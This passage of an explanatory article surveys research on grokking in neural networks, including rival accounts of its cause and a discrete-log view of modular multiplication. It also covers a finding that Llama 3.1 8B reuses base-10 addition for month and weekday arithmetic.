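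*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that Varma and colleagues used this account to predict two new effects and then observed both. In "ungrokking", a network that has learned to generalise goes back to memorising when researchers continue training it on far fewer examples. In "semi-grokking", a network trained on a borderline number of examples improves late and only partly. This is strong evidence for the account because the researchers changed the supposed cause and got the effects they had predicted.

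This does not mean that all grokking has the same cause. Some researchers once suspected that it happened only in transformers, but *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) recounts how others soon found it in other kinds of network. It even occurs in simple linear models, which have no circuits to compete. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that for some of these models, mathematicians can calculate when grokking will happen from the number of examples and how strongly the weights are restrained. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple setting in which grokking occurs without weight decay.

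Other accounts emphasise different parts of the process. Kumar and colleagues think that a network first fits the data with the features it started with and learns useful features only later. In *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (2026), Luo, Gagné and colleagues picture the possible settings of the weights as a ball. Training starts near the surface, soon reaches a shell where the network memorises, and takes much longer to drift into a core where it generalises. From this they deduce how the delay depends on the learning rate, the number of examples per step and the strength of the restraint, and their experiments support them. The most exact theories still rest on narrow assumptions. For instance, *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) is exact only for models whose output is a linear function of their weights.

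*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) points out that researchers have not combined these accounts into one. Perhaps they shouldn't expect to, because similar learning curves can have different causes, as *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* warns. "Grokking" may then be a class like dropsy, with one visible symptom that several mechanisms can produce.

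Researchers also cannot yet use the inner workings of a network to predict the jump. Nanda and colleagues had to know which five frequencies the finished network would use before they could measure progress towards them. They hoped that others would find measures that work in advance, but according to the 2026 survey, researchers still typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages.

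### Other tasks and larger models

The circle algorithm has helped researchers explain networks that do other arithmetic. Furuta and colleagues had looked for a few clear frequencies in transformers that multiply, but found a mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds a simpler pattern by renumbering the inputs. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number except 0 is a power of 3, and we can multiply two numbers by adding their exponents. For example, 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁹. The powers repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ equals 3³, which is 6. This matches ordinary multiplication, since 5 × 4 = 20, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. Once the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, the network's multiplication looked like addition on a circle. This renumbering needs a prime modulus, and *Multiplication Beyond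 Groups* (2026) extends the analysis to moduli that are not prime, where some multiplications cannot be undone.

Large language models are much harder to explain, because addition is only one of the many things they do. Nanda and colleagues said that even their small network took a lot of manual work. As of 2026, the proofs and the derivations about training apply to small networks, and in large models researchers have mostly found parts that resemble those in the small ones.

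*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* describes one such finding, by Feucht and colleagues, in Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model with about 8 billion weights. They found that the model answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" with the same base-10 addition mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, and that it also reuses this mechanism for weekdays and hours. August is the eighth month, so the sum is 14, which the model still has to convert to February. Someone who had studied only the small networks would expect the model to use a circle of twelve months.
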